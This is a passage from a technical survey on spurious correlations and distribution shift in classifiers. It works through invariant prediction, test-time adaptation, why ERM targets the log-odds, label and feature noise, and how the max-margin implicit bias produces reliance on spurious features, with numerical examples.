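|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom x_4 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The full predictor, which uses every variable, beats the better invariant set as long as t is below √(3/2), about 1.22, and beats the causes alone up to about 2.45. Both shifts are larger than the noise's standard deviation of 1. The full predictor's error grows without limit as t increases further.

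The example also shows that a method for finding causes from data can miss some of them. Invariant causal prediction collects every set of features whose relation to the label is the same in all training environments, then keeps only the features common to all those sets. If there are two training environments that differ only in the constant in the rule for x_1, the method collects every set that includes x_1, and x_1 is the only feature those sets share. Although x_1 is a genuine cause, a predictor based on it alone treats x_2 as part of the noise, so when the average of x_2 moves by t, every prediction is off by t. The error is 2 + t², which is larger at every t than the error of a predictor that uses all four features.

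Choosing between whole feature sets is cruder than it needs to be. Suppose that only x_3 shifts, by an unknown amount between -T and T. Start from the prediction x_1 + x_2 and correct it with each symptom, adding w_3·(x_3 - x_1 - x_2) and w_4·(x_4 - x_1 - x_2). The worst-case squared error is

(1 - w_3 - w_4)² + w_3² + w_4² + T²·w_3².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

w_3 = 1/(3 + 2T²), w_4 = (1 + T²)/(3 + 2T²),

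and a worst-case error of (1 + T²)/(3 + 2T²). At T = √(3/2), where the full predictor and the better invariant one tie at 0.5, this compromise achieves 0.42. As T grows the error approaches 0.5 and the weight on x_3 approaches zero, but neither gets there for any finite T.

That differs from the two-Gaussian model, where the spurious weight is exactly zero whenever the interval contains 0. The results differ because the shift here moves the symptom's average but does not change how the symptom varies with y. In the two-Gaussian model, changing a alters that relation, and setting a to 0 removes it.

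In the formula, the limit T acts as a penalty on the weight of the shifting feature. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2021) belongs to a family of methods for this situation. Kostin and colleagues describe these methods as keeping non-invariant features on the assumption that shifts are bounded, though someone still has to specify the bound.

Unlabelled inputs from the test environment can replace some of the guesswork. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study linear regression in which a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, and the distribution of that variable changes. They restrict the predictor to a subspace of the inputs, spanned by the columns of a matrix V, and choose V and the weights α to minimise

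training error + ν·‖α‖² + (η/2)·‖Vᵀ(M_test - M_train)V‖²,

where M is the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs. The last term is large if the subspace contains directions in which the inputs have visibly changed. Raising η trades accuracy in training for stability. They prove that with enough regularisation nearly all local optima line up with a subspace that the hidden variable does not affect.

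Their motivating data concern the economic output of European regions, with a model trained on rural regions and applied to historically urban ones. Urbanisation shifts between the two, while they expect the quality of institutions to be stable. The method can detect the shift because the hidden variable affects the inputs. If the variable's effect on the label changed, which their model excludes, the inputs would stay the same and the method could not detect the change.

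### What a few labelled test examples are worth

With some labelled data from the test environment, one can check which predictor works there. Kostin and colleagues ask how many labelled examples this takes for linear regression with squared loss. One option is to ignore the training environments and fit all d features to the n test-environment examples, which gives an error that exceeds the optimum by order d/n. The other is to train one predictor per candidate feature set on the plentiful data from the training environments, then use the n test-environment examples to choose among them.

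The answer depends on the gap Δ between the test risk of the best candidate and that of the others. The procedure discards candidates that are clearly worse than refitting, then repeatedly averages the remaining ones and drops those too far from the average. It matches the best candidate if n is at least of order log(number of candidates)/Δ. This result assumes abundant old data, a best candidate that is close to optimal, and n of at least roughly d·log d. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may need a gap of order 1/√n, while the procedure needs a gap of only order 1/n.

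The matching lower bound concerns two candidates. If n is below a constant divided by Δ, then any method that must pick one of them will, on some problem, incur the worse candidate's risk with at least a fixed probability. Methods that may return something other than the two candidates do little better, since they still incur an excess error of at least Δ/8. So a list of feature sets that contains an excellent one can be of little use when the new data are not enough to distinguish it from another set on the list.

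In the skin-cancer example, the gap between the full predictor and the better invariant one is |t²/9 - 1/6|, so when the shift is large, very few labels are needed to choose between them. In simulations with four or eight labelled examples, the procedure kept all features when the shift was small. It chose the invariant set when the shift was large, even when the candidates were all possible subsets and no causal knowledge was supplied. With four examples and a medium shift, it did worse than the invariant predictor, and the shortfall grew with the number of candidates. With eight examples, the shortfall was much smaller. Medium shifts are difficult because the wrong choice already hurts performance, but a few labels are not enough to reveal it.

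### Using the spurious feature without test labels

All the worst-case results so far concern a fixed classifier. A batch of unlabelled test inputs can reveal how the spurious feature relates to the label in the current environment, so the classifier can adapt to it. In the earlier case a ∈ {-2, +2}, this cuts the error from 15.9% to 1.3%.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) turns this into a general method. It starts from a classifier that uses only the invariant feature and outputs a probability for each label. On the test batch it then takes these steps:

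1. Draw a provisional label for each input at random, using the invariant classifier's probabilities.
2. Fit a second classifier that predicts the provisional label from the spurious feature.
3. Correct that classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. Add the log-odds of the two classifiers and subtract the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

The correction in step 3 is the interesting part. Write ε₁ and ε₀ for the probabilities that a provisional label is right when the true label is +1 and -1. One can estimate both from the invariant classifier's own probabilities. If q is the second classifier's probability of a provisional +1, then the probability of a true +1 is

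(q + ε₀ - 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ - 1).

In the paper's synthetic data, both features are ±1 and the invariant one agrees with the label 75% of the time. In the test environment, the spurious feature agrees only 10% of the time. A provisional label is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among inputs with x_sp = +1, 10% have the true label +1, so the share of provisional +1 labels is 0.1·0.625 + 0.9·0.375 = 0.4. The correction gives (0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1, which is the true share, so the spurious feature now counts as strong evidence against the label it used to indicate.

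In the experiment, the spurious feature agreed with the label 95% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test environment, ERM was 9.9% accurate, invariant risk minimisation 74.9% and the adapted classifier 89.2%, where the best possible accuracy was 90%. The adapted classifier can be more accurate than the teacher it learns from because the teacher's mistakes average out. In principle, with a large enough batch, the invariant feature only has to predict the label slightly better than chance.

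The theorem behind this method assumes that the two features are independent given the label and that the invariant classifier's probabilities are accurate, or *calibrated*. If the spurious feature is instead a copy of the invariant one, independence fails. The share of provisional +1 labels among inputs with x_sp = +1 is then 0.75, and the formula returns 1.5, which the algorithm cuts to 1. The predictions stay the same, but the classifier now assigns probability 1 to predictions that are right 75% of the time. Milder violations may do less harm. On a second synthetic dataset that breaks the independence assumption, the method still reached 88.6%, against 69.6% for invariant risk minimisation.

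The gains were smaller on real images. When the training images were photographs, paintings and cartoons, accuracy on sketches was 71.8%, compared with 65.4% for ERM. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally once properly tuned.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use similar algebra in a harder case, where the rule that generates the label from its causes changes too. Suppose some child of the label has an average that depends on the label and on a cause x_1 in the same way everywhere. Call this average g₁(x_1) for one class and g₂(x_1) for the other. In the test environment the child's average at a given x_1 is a mix of the two, weighted by the unknown class probabilities, so

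P(class 1 | x_1) = (average of the child at x_1 - g₂(x_1)) / (g₁(x_1) - g₂(x_1)).

If the child averages 2 in class 1 and 0 in the other class, and it averages 0.5 in the test data, the probability of class 1 is 25%. The method estimates g₁ and g₂ from labelled training data and the average from unlabelled test data. It fails if g₁ and g₂ are equal or if either changes between training and test data. Goddard and Xiang report that it outperformed the standard and invariance-based baselines they tried, both on simulated data and on data from a light tunnel with controlled interventions.

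For data that fall into groups, *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) makes a different assumption. The proportions of the combinations of animal and background can change, but the distribution of pictures within each combination, such as cows on grass, stays the same. The paper trains a classifier to predict animal and background jointly. At test time, it multiplies each combination's predicted probability by the combination's new frequency divided by its old one, rescales the results to sum to one, and adds them up over backgrounds to get the probability of each animal.

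The algorithm estimates the new frequencies from the unlabelled batch. It starts with the training frequencies, computes the probability of each combination for every image, averages these probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. This requires background labels in training and calibrated probabilities. In tests on coloured digits and chest X-rays with batches of up to 512 images, the adapted classifier matched the invariant one when the label and nuisance attribute were unrelated, and did better the more strongly they were related, in either direction.

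Results were mixed on benchmarks where group proportions vary naturally. On Waterbirds, where the largest group shrinks from 73% of the training data to 39% of the test data, the method's average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for ERM. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the largest group grows from 55% to 65%, and ERM was more accurate, at 88.0% compared with 85.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that ERM benefits there from having learned a representation suited to the majority.

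When its assumptions hold, adaptation removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because the classifier approaches the best one for each environment. But adaptation needs a batch from a single environment, and a system that must answer the first query does not have one. If the invariant feature is fully predictive, adaptation has no benefit.

### Do causal predictors do better in practice?

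Predictors restricted to causes or other invariant features have often performed poorly on realistic benchmarks. Kostin and colleagues write that plain ERM frequently outperforms methods built on causal invariance, citing three studies, including *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The reasons they give are that the invariant features usually cannot be identified from the training environments, and that even the correct ones may predict weakly in the test environment.

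The interval solution makes this record unsurprising. If a benchmark's test environments are other regions or later years, many spurious relations will have weakened without vanishing or reversing, so a predictor that uses them should win. Such a result is good evidence about ordinary shifts but little evidence about a reversal, because the benchmark may not contain one.

Causal information can still help a predictor that is not restricted to causal features. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal structure to decide which new features to construct from a table of data. On Folktables, prediction tasks drawn from US census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method guided by correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three shifts. The experiment compares ways of building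 features, so it does not show that causal features alone would beat all features.

### Planning for the worst shift or for likely ones

Suppose that in the two-Gaussian model a = 1 is the normal state of affairs and there is a 10% chance of a complete reversal to a = -1. The weights with the lowest expected error are about u = 0.87 and v = 0.5:

| Weights | a = 1 | a = -1 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
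| Invariant feature only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| u = 0.87, v = 0.5 | 8.6% | 35.7% | 11.3% |
| Equal weights | 7.9% | 50.0% | 12.1% |

Even equal weights have a lower average error than the invariant classifier as long as the chance of a reversal is below 19%. Moving a small weight onto x_sp changes the error in environment a at a rate proportional to -a. Ignoring the spurious feature therefore minimises expected error only if a averages zero over the environments one expects. Otherwise, some weight on x_sp with the same sign as that average lowers the expected error.

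This argument is strong when there are many deployments and successes in some can offset mistakes in others. It is weaker for a hospital that will see only one value of a, and whose patients gain nothing from good results elsewhere. It also requires assuming a probability for the reversal, and training environments that all have a near 1 give little evidence about whether that probability is 1% or 30%.

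The probability of a shift may also depend on the classifier. In the car insurer example, drivers have more reason to repaint their cars the more the premium depends on colour. Kühne and colleagues cite a related finding from insurance that monitors driving to set the price: drivers behaved differently while monitored, which made the predictions worse. Past frequencies of shifts are then a poor guide, because they date from before anyone had a motive to cause a shift.

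Even here the worst case can be too pessimistic, because drivers want a low premium rather than the largest possible prediction error. Kühne and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk over all the interventions available to the drivers is an upper bound on the risk after they react. This bound holds whatever the drivers want, so it is useful when their motives are unclear. An insurer who knows their motives may be able to keep a manipulable feature that the worst-case analysis would discard.

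## What minimising the average logistic loss aims for

The classifier that ERM aims for depends only on the pooled training distribution, not on the environments where we may later use it. With unlimited data, the average training loss becomes the expected loss. If the model can also give any output at any input, we can minimise it separately at each input.

### The target is the log-odds

Fix an input x, and let q be the probability that y = +1 given x in the training distribution. An output f at this input has expected logistic loss

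q·log(1 + exp(-f)) + (1 - q)·log(1 + exp(f)).

The derivative with respect to f is 1/(1 + exp(-f)) - q. The loss is convex in f, so the minimum is where the derivative is zero:

f(x) = log(q/(1 - q)).

This is the log-odds of the label given all the features. Any other output implies a different probability for y = +1, and the extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the implied one, as *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) notes. Any feature, stable or unstable, that adds information about the label in the training data affects q, and therefore f.

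In the two-Gaussian model, the features are independent given the label, so their log-odds add up. x_inv contributes

(x_inv + 1)²/2 - (x_inv - 1)²/2 = 2·x_inv,

and x_sp contributes 2a·x_sp in the same way. Training at a = 2 therefore aims for 2·x_inv + 4·x_sp. Scaled to u² + v² = 1, the weights are u = 0.45 and v = 0.89, and the error Φ(-(u + av)) comes out as follows:

| Classifier | a = 2 | a = 0 | a = -2 |
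|---|---|---|---|
| ERM's target, 2·x_inv + 4·x_sp | 1.3% | 32.7% | 91.0% |
| Invariant classifier, 2·x_inv | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

No classifier has a lower error at a = 2 than the one ERM aims for, and more data or longer training would only bring the trained classifier closer to this target. The target is also minimax-optimal if a always stays between 2 and 3, but not if a can be 0 or -2. After a full reversal, ERM's classifier assigns high probability to wrong labels, and its average logistic loss rises from about 0.03 at a = 2 to about 6.2 at a = -2, while the invariant classifier's stays at 0.36.

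Changing the loss to squared error would not help. With labels of +1 and -1, squared error is lowest at f = 2q - 1, which in this example is tanh(x_inv + 2·x_sp). This function has the same sign as the log-odds at every input, so it makes the same mistakes.

### Pooling environments

Now suppose half the training data come from a = 2 and half from a = -2. x_sp is uninformative in this mixture, as shown earlier, so ERM's target is the invariant classifier.

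An unequal pool does not have this effect. If a share s of the data comes from a = 2 and the rest from a = -2, the log-odds are 2·x_inv plus

log[(s·exp(2·x_sp) + (1 - s)·exp(-2·x_sp)) / (s·exp(-2·x_sp) + (1 - s)·exp(2·x_sp))].

At s = 0.9, this second term levels off at log 9, about 2.2, for large x_sp and at -2.2 for very negative x_sp. The spurious feature can then shift the output by as much as a change of 1.1 in x_inv would. The resulting classifier errs on about 3% of examples at a = 2 and 51% at a = -2. Its average error over the pool is 7.7%, less than half the invariant classifier's 15.9%, because only a tenth of the data comes from the environment where it does badly.

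A linear model's spurious weight is zero only if a averages zero over the pool, the same condition as for expected error. A more flexible model can use x_sp even then. For example, if a = 2 for a third of the data and a = -1 for the rest, a averages zero, but x_sp = 1 is evidence for the label -1 and x_sp = 4 is evidence for +1.

Pooling therefore removes the spurious feature only when its correlations with the label happen to cancel across environments. Each environment's share of a real pool usually depends on how much data its source could supply, and there is no reason to expect those shares to make the correlations cancel.

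### When the invariant feature determines the label

If x_inv is fully predictive, it alone determines q, which is 0 or 1 at every input. The log-odds are then plus or minus infinity, which no finite output can equal.

As in the four-point model, scaling up the weights of any linear classifier that gets every training example right drives its average loss towards 0. No finite weights make the loss exactly 0, so it has no minimiser.

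In the four-point model with B = 1 and p = 0.9, the weights (10, 0) have a loss of about 0.000045. The weights (20, 10), which rely partly on the background, have a loss ten times smaller because they are larger. The weights (30, 0) have an even lower loss, but scaling up (20, 10) enough gives a lower loss than (30, 0).

In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) recall Albert and Anderson's general theorem that logistic regression has a finite minimiser if and only if the classes overlap. The classes overlap when every choice of weights puts at least one example on the right side of the boundary and at least one on the wrong side.

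ERM can thus end up using a spurious feature for two quite different reasons:

- **The invariant feature is partially predictive.** If x_sp adds information in the training data, the minimiser of the loss uses it. Better optimisation and more data from the same distribution make no difference. One has to change the training distribution or the objective.
- **The invariant feature is fully predictive and the training data are separable.** The loss can approach 0 with the invariant classifier, but also with many classifiers that use x_sp. The loss no longer determines the classifier, so the optimiser does, through its starting point, its path and the time at which it stops. (For linear models, gradient descent turns towards the max-margin classifier.)

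In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction. They note that in a task such as identifying a person's hair colour from a photograph, the best possible predictor for the training distribution ignores the shortcut, yet trained models use it. They reproduced this with logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 features, where one feature determined the label and a spurious one agreed with the label 90% of the time. The training loss fell to the order of 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck. But accuracy was below 40% on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. This supports Nagarajan and colleagues' objection that missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

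### Noise in the labels

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, divide the field's test problems along similar lines, but their criterion is whether the invariant features are "fully informative", meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once those features are known. This is a weaker condition than being fully predictive, because fully informative features can still leave some labels unpredictable.

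The difference matters when labels contain mistakes. Suppose that a random 10% of the labels in the four-point model are recorded wrongly. If the background depends on the actual animal, it carries no information about which labels are wrong. The log-odds of the recorded label are then log 9 · x_inv, or about 2.2·x_inv. This is a finite and unique minimiser with no spurious weight, so with unlimited data the label noise leads ERM to the invariant classifier.

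If the background instead depends on the recorded label, mistakes included, it provides independent evidence about that label. The log-odds become

log 9 · x_inv + log(p/(1 - p)) · x_sp/B.

At p = 0.95, the background's coefficient is about 2.9, compared with 2.2 for the animal. ERM's classifier therefore predicts the class the background indicates whenever the two disagree. If the backgrounds swap completely, it predicts the opposite class to the one the animal indicates every time.

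Coloured MNIST, a benchmark of tinted handwritten digits, exists in both forms. In the original version, by Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour carries information about the noisy label that the digit does not. In a later variant, the digit is fully informative about the label. Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people resemble the variant, because people label what they see in the object. They mention blurred objects as an exception, since the labeller may then rely on the background.

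The reassuring case also requires a model that can represent the log-odds. Suppose some animals are easier to recognise than others, so that y·x_inv varies, and 10% of labels are still wrong. The true log-odds jump from -2.2 to 2.2 at x_inv = 0, which a linear function of x_inv cannot reproduce. The best linear classifier gives the background some positive weight, because a two-valued feature helps approximate the jump.

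With limited data, even a noisy problem can become separable. Cover showed that, in the limit of large problems, a linear classifier can fit labels that are pure coin flips once the number of features exceeds half the number of examples. Candès and Sur extended this result to labels that depend on the features, and found that the stronger the dependence, the fewer features separation requires. So when a large model fits every example of a noisy problem, it can be true both that the log-odds it should approximate include the spurious feature and that its training loss does not determine which classifier it learns.

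### Noise in the invariant feature

Noise in the invariant feature gives an intermediate case. An animal's shape may determine the label exactly, while the camera records the shape imperfectly. Let x_inv be normal with mean y and variance σ² in place of 1. The log-odds in training are then

2·x_inv/σ² + 2a·x_sp,

so the spurious weight relative to the invariant one is a·σ², which fades smoothly to zero as the noise disappears. Nagarajan and colleagues use this model to show why a noisy invariant feature makes ERM's failure unsurprising. (They print σ where the exact formula has σ², which does not affect their conclusion.) With training at a = 2, the errors are:

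| σ | Invariant classifier | ERM's target at a = 2 | ERM's target at a = -2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | below 0.001% | 0.4% |

The middle row is the worrying one because a feature that is wrong 2.3% of the time might be mistaken for a fully predictive one in practice, yet ERM's classifier is no more accurate than random guessing after the reversal.

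Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove a counterpart for linear regression with squared loss and unlimited data. A hidden quantity z, such as a student's knowledge, fully determines the target. The model receives z plus independent noise, along with the student's group, which has no effect on the target once z is known. Without noise, least squares ignores the group. With noise, and for a target equal to z, it gives the group a weight of

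(difference between the group averages of z) · noise variance / (noise variance + average variance of z within groups).

In their example, z averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other, and the noise has variance 1. The average variance within groups is 2/3, so the weight on group is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8, and the weight on the noisy measurement falls from 1 to 0.4. Two students with the same knowledge but in different groups get predictions that differ by 1.8 on average. As the noise increases, this gap approaches 3, the difference between the group averages.

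The group is useful here because it provides information about z that the noisy measurement lacks. Although z determines the target, the model never observes z, so this is a case of a partially predictive feature. More data of the same kind would not help. If the two groups' averages later become equal, adding the new data to the pool shrinks the gap only about as fast as the old data's share of the pool falls.

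### A spurious weight without the logistic loss

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a setting in which the label depends only on the invariant features and noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the invariant ones. They fit a linear model by ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they keep an input's spurious part, replace its invariant part with that of an unrelated example, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero for a model that ignores the spurious features.

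At λ = 0, with more examples than features, the score is zero on average over the label noise. This is because the fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error that comes only from this noise, which is unrelated to the spurious features. When λ is above zero, the score becomes positive.

An example with one invariant and one spurious feature shows why. Let both have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let the label equal the invariant feature. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the invariant weight from 1 to 0.81. The spurious feature correlates with the part of the label this leaves unpredicted, so it gets a weight of 0.14. Splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller sum of squared weights than putting it all on one.

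Tuning λ on held-out data does not bring the spurious score back to zero. Some regularisation reduces the error from noisy labels and limited data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where the spurious score is positive and still rising with λ. The proof assumes uncorrelated invariant features of equal variance and enough examples per feature. So a researcher who tunes λ this way will choose a model that relies on the spurious features, because they improve predictions on data like the training data.

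Setting λ = 0 does not solve the problem for very large models. The same paper analyses random-features models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer and train only the output weights. When these models have far more parameters than training examples, they behave like linear regression with a positive λ, even without an added penalty. This built-in λ depends on the random layer's activation function. In one simulation, it was about 0.05 for tanh, which produced a clear spurious score, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function, whose score was close to zero.

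Label noise is not essential either. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy in noiseless linear regression with more parameters than examples. This can happen even if every target value occurs equally often with every value of that feature.

These results suggest that the logistic loss alone does not explain reliance on spurious features. Squared error can also produce a spurious weight, even though it has a finite target and penalises outputs that overshoot it. The logistic loss may still contribute in separable classification, where it keeps falling as margins grow, even after every example is correct. Ridge regression and gradient descent on separable data both favour small weights among classifiers that fit the training data about equally well.

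## Why the largest-margin classifier leans on the spurious feature

On separable data, the logistic loss alone does not determine which classifier training returns. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. It is that of the *max-margin classifier* ŵ, the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i·(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

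Equivalently, no other separating boundary through the origin keeps a greater distance from its nearest training example.

The theorem covers linear classifiers f(x) = w·x. For any separable dataset, any starting point and any fixed step size that is small enough, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The length of w(t) therefore goes to infinity, while its direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to that of ŵ.

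Gradient descent ends up minimising the norm of the weights, even though the norm does not appear in the training loss, because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Each step adds a weighted sum of the vectors y_i·x_i to w, and the weight of an example is roughly exp(-margin) once its margin is large. An example with margin 10 then counts about 150 times as much as one with margin 15. As the margins grow, only the examples with the smallest margins still matter, and w becomes a combination of their vectors y_i·x_i with non-negative coefficients, which is the form the solution of the minimisation problem must have.

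The theorem covers a classifier with an intercept b if b is treated as the weight on a constant input, but the norm then includes b², unlike in the standard max-margin problem. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam change the outcome, though Puli and colleagues cite later proofs of a similar bias towards the max-margin classifier for Adam and RMSProp.

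### The four-point model does not fail

The obvious next step is to compute the max-margin classifier for the four-point model. Its weights must satisfy

w_inv + B·w_sp ≥ 1 (majority) and w_inv - B·w_sp ≥ 1 (minority).

Adding the two inequalities gives w_inv ≥ 1, so the smallest possible norm is 1, and only w = (1, 0) reaches it. The max-margin classifier therefore puts no weight on the background.

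The largest-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for every p below 1, because the constraints depend on which points occur in the training data and not on how often, so a single minority example, such as a cow on sand, is enough. Without any minority example, the second constraint disappears and the solution becomes (1, B)/(1 + B²), which gives both features equal weight when B = 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues present this as a puzzle. Gradient descent approaches the robust classifier on the four-point model, even though the model seems to contain everything essential about the cows and camels. (Separately, training that stops after a finite time can still leave a spurious weight.) So the model must lack something that real data have.

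### A worked example

What it lacks is variation in the invariant feature. Suppose that x_inv still has the same sign as the label but is larger for animals that are easier to recognise. Write each point as (invariant, spurious), and let the training data consist of majority points y·(1, 2) and minority points y·(6, -2). The constraints are now

w_inv + 2·w_sp ≥ 1 and 6·w_inv - 2·w_sp ≥ 1.

At the solution both hold with equality. Adding them gives 7·w_inv = 2, so w_inv = 2/7 and w_sp = 5/14.

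| Classifier | Margin on y·(1, 2) | Margin on y·(6, -2) | Margin on unseen y·(1, -2) | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant, (1, 0) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-margin, (2/7, 5/14) | 1 | 1 | -3/7 | 0.21 |

The invariant classifier needs a weight of 1 to give the hard majority points a margin of 1, and the easy minority points then have a margin of 6, far more than they need. The max-margin classifier instead gets most of its margin on the majority points from the background, which predicts their label correctly. This lowers the margin on the minority points, but they have enough to spare. Its norm is less than half that of the invariant classifier, but it misclassifies a hard-to-recognise cow on sand, because any animal on the wrong background needs x_inv above 2.5 to be classified correctly.

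The example may look rigged, since there is no reason why cows on sand should be easier to recognise than cows on grass. But a small sample can look like this even when the two groups are equally hard. Let x_inv have strength between 1 and 11, uniformly, in both groups. In a large majority group, the hardest example will have a strength very close to 1. Among k minority examples, the hardest has an average strength of 1 + 10/(k + 1). Putting that average into the same calculation gives:

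| Minority examples | Strength of the hardest | Max-margin weights | Margin on unseen y·(1, -2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | (0.29, 0.36) | -0.43 |
| 4 | 3 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | (0.67, 0.17) | 0.33 |
| 99 | 1.1 | (0.95, 0.02) | 0.90 |

The spurious weight now depends on the size of the minority group, as it does in real classifiers. How often a point occurs does not affect the max-margin solution, but group size still matters because a larger group contains harder examples.

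### Ruling out the easy explanations

Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to show that this mechanism operates even when nothing else makes the task difficult, so they studied only tasks that satisfy five constraints, each of which rules out another known way for ERM to fail.

| Constraint | How ERM can fail without it |
|---|---|
| The invariant feature is fully predictive. | The spurious feature adds information, so the log-odds include it. |
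| The distribution of x_inv is the same in every environment. | Test examples can lie closer to the true boundary than any training example did. |
| Given the label, x_inv and x_sp are independent. | If x_inv + x_sp equals the label throughout training, the max-margin boundary can follow that relation. |
| In training, there is one spurious feature with two values. | Many weak spurious features can add up to a strong one. |
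| The input presents x_inv and x_sp as separate coordinates. | A coordinate that mixes the two can be useful and still carry the spurious feature with it. |

The constraint on the number of spurious features rules out a surprisingly strong effect. Suppose that the invariant feature is a single coordinate equal to the label, and that each of 10,000 spurious coordinates independently agrees with the label slightly more than 60% of the time. Each spurious coordinate predicts the label poorly on its own, but their sum separates the training data with a large margin. By the paper's bound, the norm of the spurious weights is then at least ten times the invariant weight.

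For the last constraint, let the input be (x_inv, x_inv + x_sp), with x_inv = y and x_sp = ±0.5. Both coordinates always have the same sign as y. The max-margin weights are (0.8, 0.4), so the classifier computes 1.2·x_inv + 0.4·x_sp. It misclassifies an input when x_sp has the opposite sign to y and a magnitude above 3.

The worked example with fixed points violates the independence constraint because x_inv is larger in the minority. The version with uniform strengths satisfies the constraint, and the imbalance there exists only in the sample.

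### Geometric skew

In two dimensions, the outcome depends on the hardest example in each group, but with many features it depends on the norm needed to fit each group. Let w_all be the smallest weight vector that uses only invariant features and gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let w_min be the smallest that does so for every example in the minority group. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between their norms a *geometric skew*. In the worked example, ‖w_all‖ is 1 and ‖w_min‖ is 1/6.

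Their theorem bounds the spurious weight from both sides. In the form that the proof yields,

B·w_sp ≥ 1 - 2·√( (‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖)² + 1/(2B·‖w_all‖)² ),

B·|w_sp| ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ - 1.

The paper's informal statement, for B = 1, gives the looser lower bound 1 - 2·√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) and omits the small term. The lower bound also requires that no majority example fall on the wrong side of w_min's boundary, and that fitting the minority take less than about half the norm needed to fit the majority. The upper bound requires only that fitting the minority take no more norm than fitting the majority.

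The lower bound comes from comparing the max-margin classifier with one that has w_sp = 1/B and uses 2·w_min for the invariant features. On majority examples, the background adds 1 to the comparison classifier's margin and the invariant features add at least 0. On minority examples, the background subtracts 1 and the invariant features add 2. Every example therefore has a margin of at least 1, at a squared norm of 1/B² + 4·‖w_min‖², and the max-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm than that. But a classifier with a small w_sp must get a margin of at least 1 - B·|w_sp| on every example from its invariant features alone, which requires a norm of at least (1 - B·|w_sp|)·‖w_all‖. So if the comparison classifier's norm is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, the max-margin classifier's w_sp cannot be small.

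The upper bound follows from the reverse argument. A spurious weight reduces the margins of the group it hurts by B·|w_sp|, and the invariant features must make up the difference. The norm is then at least (1 + B·|w_sp|)·‖w_min‖, and it cannot exceed ‖w_all‖, because w_all is also a valid solution.

For the worked example, the bounds place B·w_sp between 0.40 and 5, and the true value is 0.71. The bounds are loose, as the paper acknowledges, but they give the right behavior at both extremes. As the minority shrinks and can be fit with a very small norm, B·w_sp rises to about 1 or more, enough for a changed background to cancel a margin of 1. The upper bound is zero when the two norms are equal, as in the four-point model, where fitting one minority example takes as large a norm as fitting all the data.

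Puli and colleagues object that a positive spurious weight need not cause errors, and they give an example with a positive w_sp and 100% test accuracy. The row for nine minority examples in the table above is another such case. The geometric skew explains why the weight is not zero, but whether the weight causes errors depends on the hardest examples the classifier is given.

### Tests on images

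The theorem assumes that classifiers need larger norms to fit larger samples. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They passed each image through a fixed random layer with 50,000 outputs and fitted max-margin classifiers to samples of up to 6,400 images. The norm grew with sample size, as it did on two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They do not prove that it must grow, but suspect that it does because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

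They then added a two-valued spurious feature, about a tenth the length of the invariant ones, that always disagreed with the label at test time. As they raised its agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

The max-margin norm is less clearly defined for neural networks, so the researchers measured how far training moved the weights from their starting values. This distance generally grew with the number of training images too. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it levelled off with Adam and a shrinking learning rate, but grew with plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed rate. The theorem therefore applies to networks only by analogy, with some support from these measurements.

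Their experiments on ResNets, the standard image networks of 2020, show how varied the resulting failures can be:

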